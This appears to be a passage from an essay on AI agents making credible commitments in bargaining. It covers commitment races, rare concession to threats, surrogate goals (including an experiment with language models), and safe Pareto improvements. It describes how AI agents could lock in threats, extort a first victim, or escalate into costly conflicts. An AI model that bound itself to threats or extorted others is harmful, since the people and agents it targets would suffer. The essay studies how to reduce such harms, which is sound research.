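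In Baumann's example, Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000, at a cost of $500 to herself, unless he pays her $1,000. She stands to gain twice what she would lose by carrying out the threat. If Bob is certain to retaliate by destroying $2,000 of her money, carrying it out would cost her $2,500, more than twice what she demands.

Baumann finds it not obvious whether readable code favours Alice, who makes the threat, or Bob, its target. Alice might see that Bob will never pay and give up, or Bob might see that Alice will certainly carry out the threat, and so pay.

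### Racing to commit first

The outcome may depend on who commits first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if they crash, each loses 100. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must then swerve or crash.

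Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices are both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before learning of any commitment by the other, even if it hasn't thought the matter through.

If both commit without knowing that the other has done so, they crash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, so they go to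 war when they meet.

The worse a crash would be, the weaker the temptation to commit. For a rough calculation, suppose an agent can commit now or wait, and that winning is worth 5, swerving −1 and a crash −100. If both agents wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Let p be the chance that the other agent has already committed unseen. Committing is worth 5(1 − p) − 100p and waiting is worth 2(1 − p) − p, so committing is better only if p is below about 3%. If a crash is worth −10 instead of −100, the limit rises to 25%. Agents should therefore be cautious when a conflict would be very damaging, unless each is confident that it is ahead of the other.

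Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent systems may not avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early pushes agents to do so before they are wise enough to choose well. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't rewrite their own minds to make a threat irrevocable. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply, argued that an agent could escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks the proposal might do no more than stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating to disaster.

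The agents could also promise to withdraw their demands if they conflict. But an agent known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment it cannot withdraw.

### Refusing threats, or giving in only sometimes

A firm that has vowed not to pay a ransom can change its mind after the attack, but a fixed program that never gives in to threats will still refuse. Anyone who reads the program in advance and wants only money will look for another target. But if the threatener has already committed, or doesn't believe what it reads, the target suffers the full harm. In the game of chicken, a program that never swerves loses 100 every time it meets another that never swerves.

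Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes giving in to threats just rarely enough that making them doesn't pay. The idea comes from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose one player offers a split of $10, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. If the fair share is $5 and the offer is $4, the other player should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so the unfair offer gains nothing. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the other player should accept with a probability just under 5/9.

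In the game of chicken above, Samin takes the fair result to be the coin toss, worth 2 to each driver. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other should swerve about 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the fair result. The other driver loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 for always swerving and 100 for never swerving.

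This works well in chicken because a crash hurts the driver who made the threat as much as the other driver. It helps a ransomware victim much less, because failed attacks cost criminals so little. With the figures used earlier, victims would have to pay less than one time in 41 to make attacks unprofitable, which is hardly different from always refusing. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse.

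Readers of the post objected that if the proposer can make another offer after a refusal, it can ask for $9 first and then suggest an equal split, which would earn it about $7.20 on average. The target can prevent this by treating its refusal as final, but it would then miss better offers made for honest reasons.

An agent might also send a representative who has no power to negotiate. Samin says a target should swerve for a boulder that happens to be rolling towards it, but not for one that somebody pushed to make the target swerve. To follow this rule, the target has to be able to tell the two apart.

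A deeper objection is that the target and the threatener each want a fixed policy that the other will adapt to. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a related point about timing in its agenda. Samin's policy deters an agent that knows about it before committing, but an agent that expected a softer target may already have committed.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Agents that can't prevent every threat may be able to make threats less destructive. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it a year later.

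*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob is unharmed. Alice must believe that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way, and she needs some reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the threat of advertisements.

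Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave like Bob's agent in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning one. Simply instructing the models to adopt the goal worked badly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model identifies a money-burning threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, without seeing the original.

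The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In separate scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The experiments tested only how the target responds, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

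Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a representative decide whether to send an army. If both send armies, each loses 3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 1.

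The countries can agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war that gave each country −3. The representatives then face the same choices as before and should make the same demands, but a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, a clash happens one time in 16, and each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country must make its instruction depend on the other giving the same one. Otherwise, the other could send its army.

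The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert. This matters because each side may expect to win and so reject any particular compromise, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how outsiders could pay for the improvement. In their version of chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the pair a total of 6. The drivers first make their choices on paper. If those choices would cause a crash, the drivers avoid it in reality, collect the 6, and pay 24 to an outsider who bought the right to that money in advance. Each driver still ends up with −9, apart from a share of the sale price, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid a crash. An outsider who thinks a crash has a 1 in 36 chance would pay up to two thirds of a point for that right. An escrow holder keeps the price hidden until the game is over so it can't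 influence the drivers.

Another approach lets agents bargain as usual and try again if they reach a conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that then replace the conflict with an outcome better for both agents.

All these methods could encourage higher demands, because agents that expect failure to do little harm have less reason to be modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda therefore suggests that an agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The methods also leave extortion as profitable as before, because Bob's agent gives up the market just as often. Bob is better off only when his agent refuses.

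### More deals or more extortion?

The best argument for making AI promises more credible is that agents will otherwise miss many deals that both sides want, as Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner did. Reputation is a weak substitute when agents can easily take new names and their records are hard to interpret. Most businesses that trade with each other can gain from a deal and have no easy way to do each other great harm. Commitments can also protect the targets of extortion, because a visible, unbreakable refusal gives extortionists a reason to stay away.

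The opposing argument is that extortionists have more to gain from commitment than honest traders do. Extortionists who cannot commit need many victims before a reputation for carrying out threats becomes profitable. An AI that could bind itself to a threat could extort its first victim, and might never need another if the threat was large enough. Honest traders already have courts, deposits and repeat customers to make their promises credible.

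I think the case for credible promises is stronger in ordinary trade, and the case against them is stronger where one agent can do another enormous harm at little loss to itself and can commit before its target does. No experiment described here has measured which effect is larger, because none let AI agents make both binding threats and binding promises.

Ideally, agents could make binding assurances but not binding threats. Courts partly achieve this, since they enforce a promise to deliver goods but not a promise to burn down a shop. An escrow service for AI agents could likewise refuse any deposit that rewards the depositor for harming someone. It would have to look beyond the wording, because a criminal could sign a harmless-looking contract with an accomplice under which he pays a fine unless he publishes a certain file by Friday. It would also need to distinguish extortion from legitimate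 warnings, such as a landlord telling a tenant to pay the rent or leave. Baumann's test is whether the threatened action would leave the target worse off than if the threatener had simply pursued its own interests, but people often disagree about what the threatener would have done in that case.

Such a service's refusal to enforce threats matters only when agents depend on it to make commitments. An agent that can lock its own code and prove to others what that code will do can commit to a threat as easily as to a promise, without outside help.
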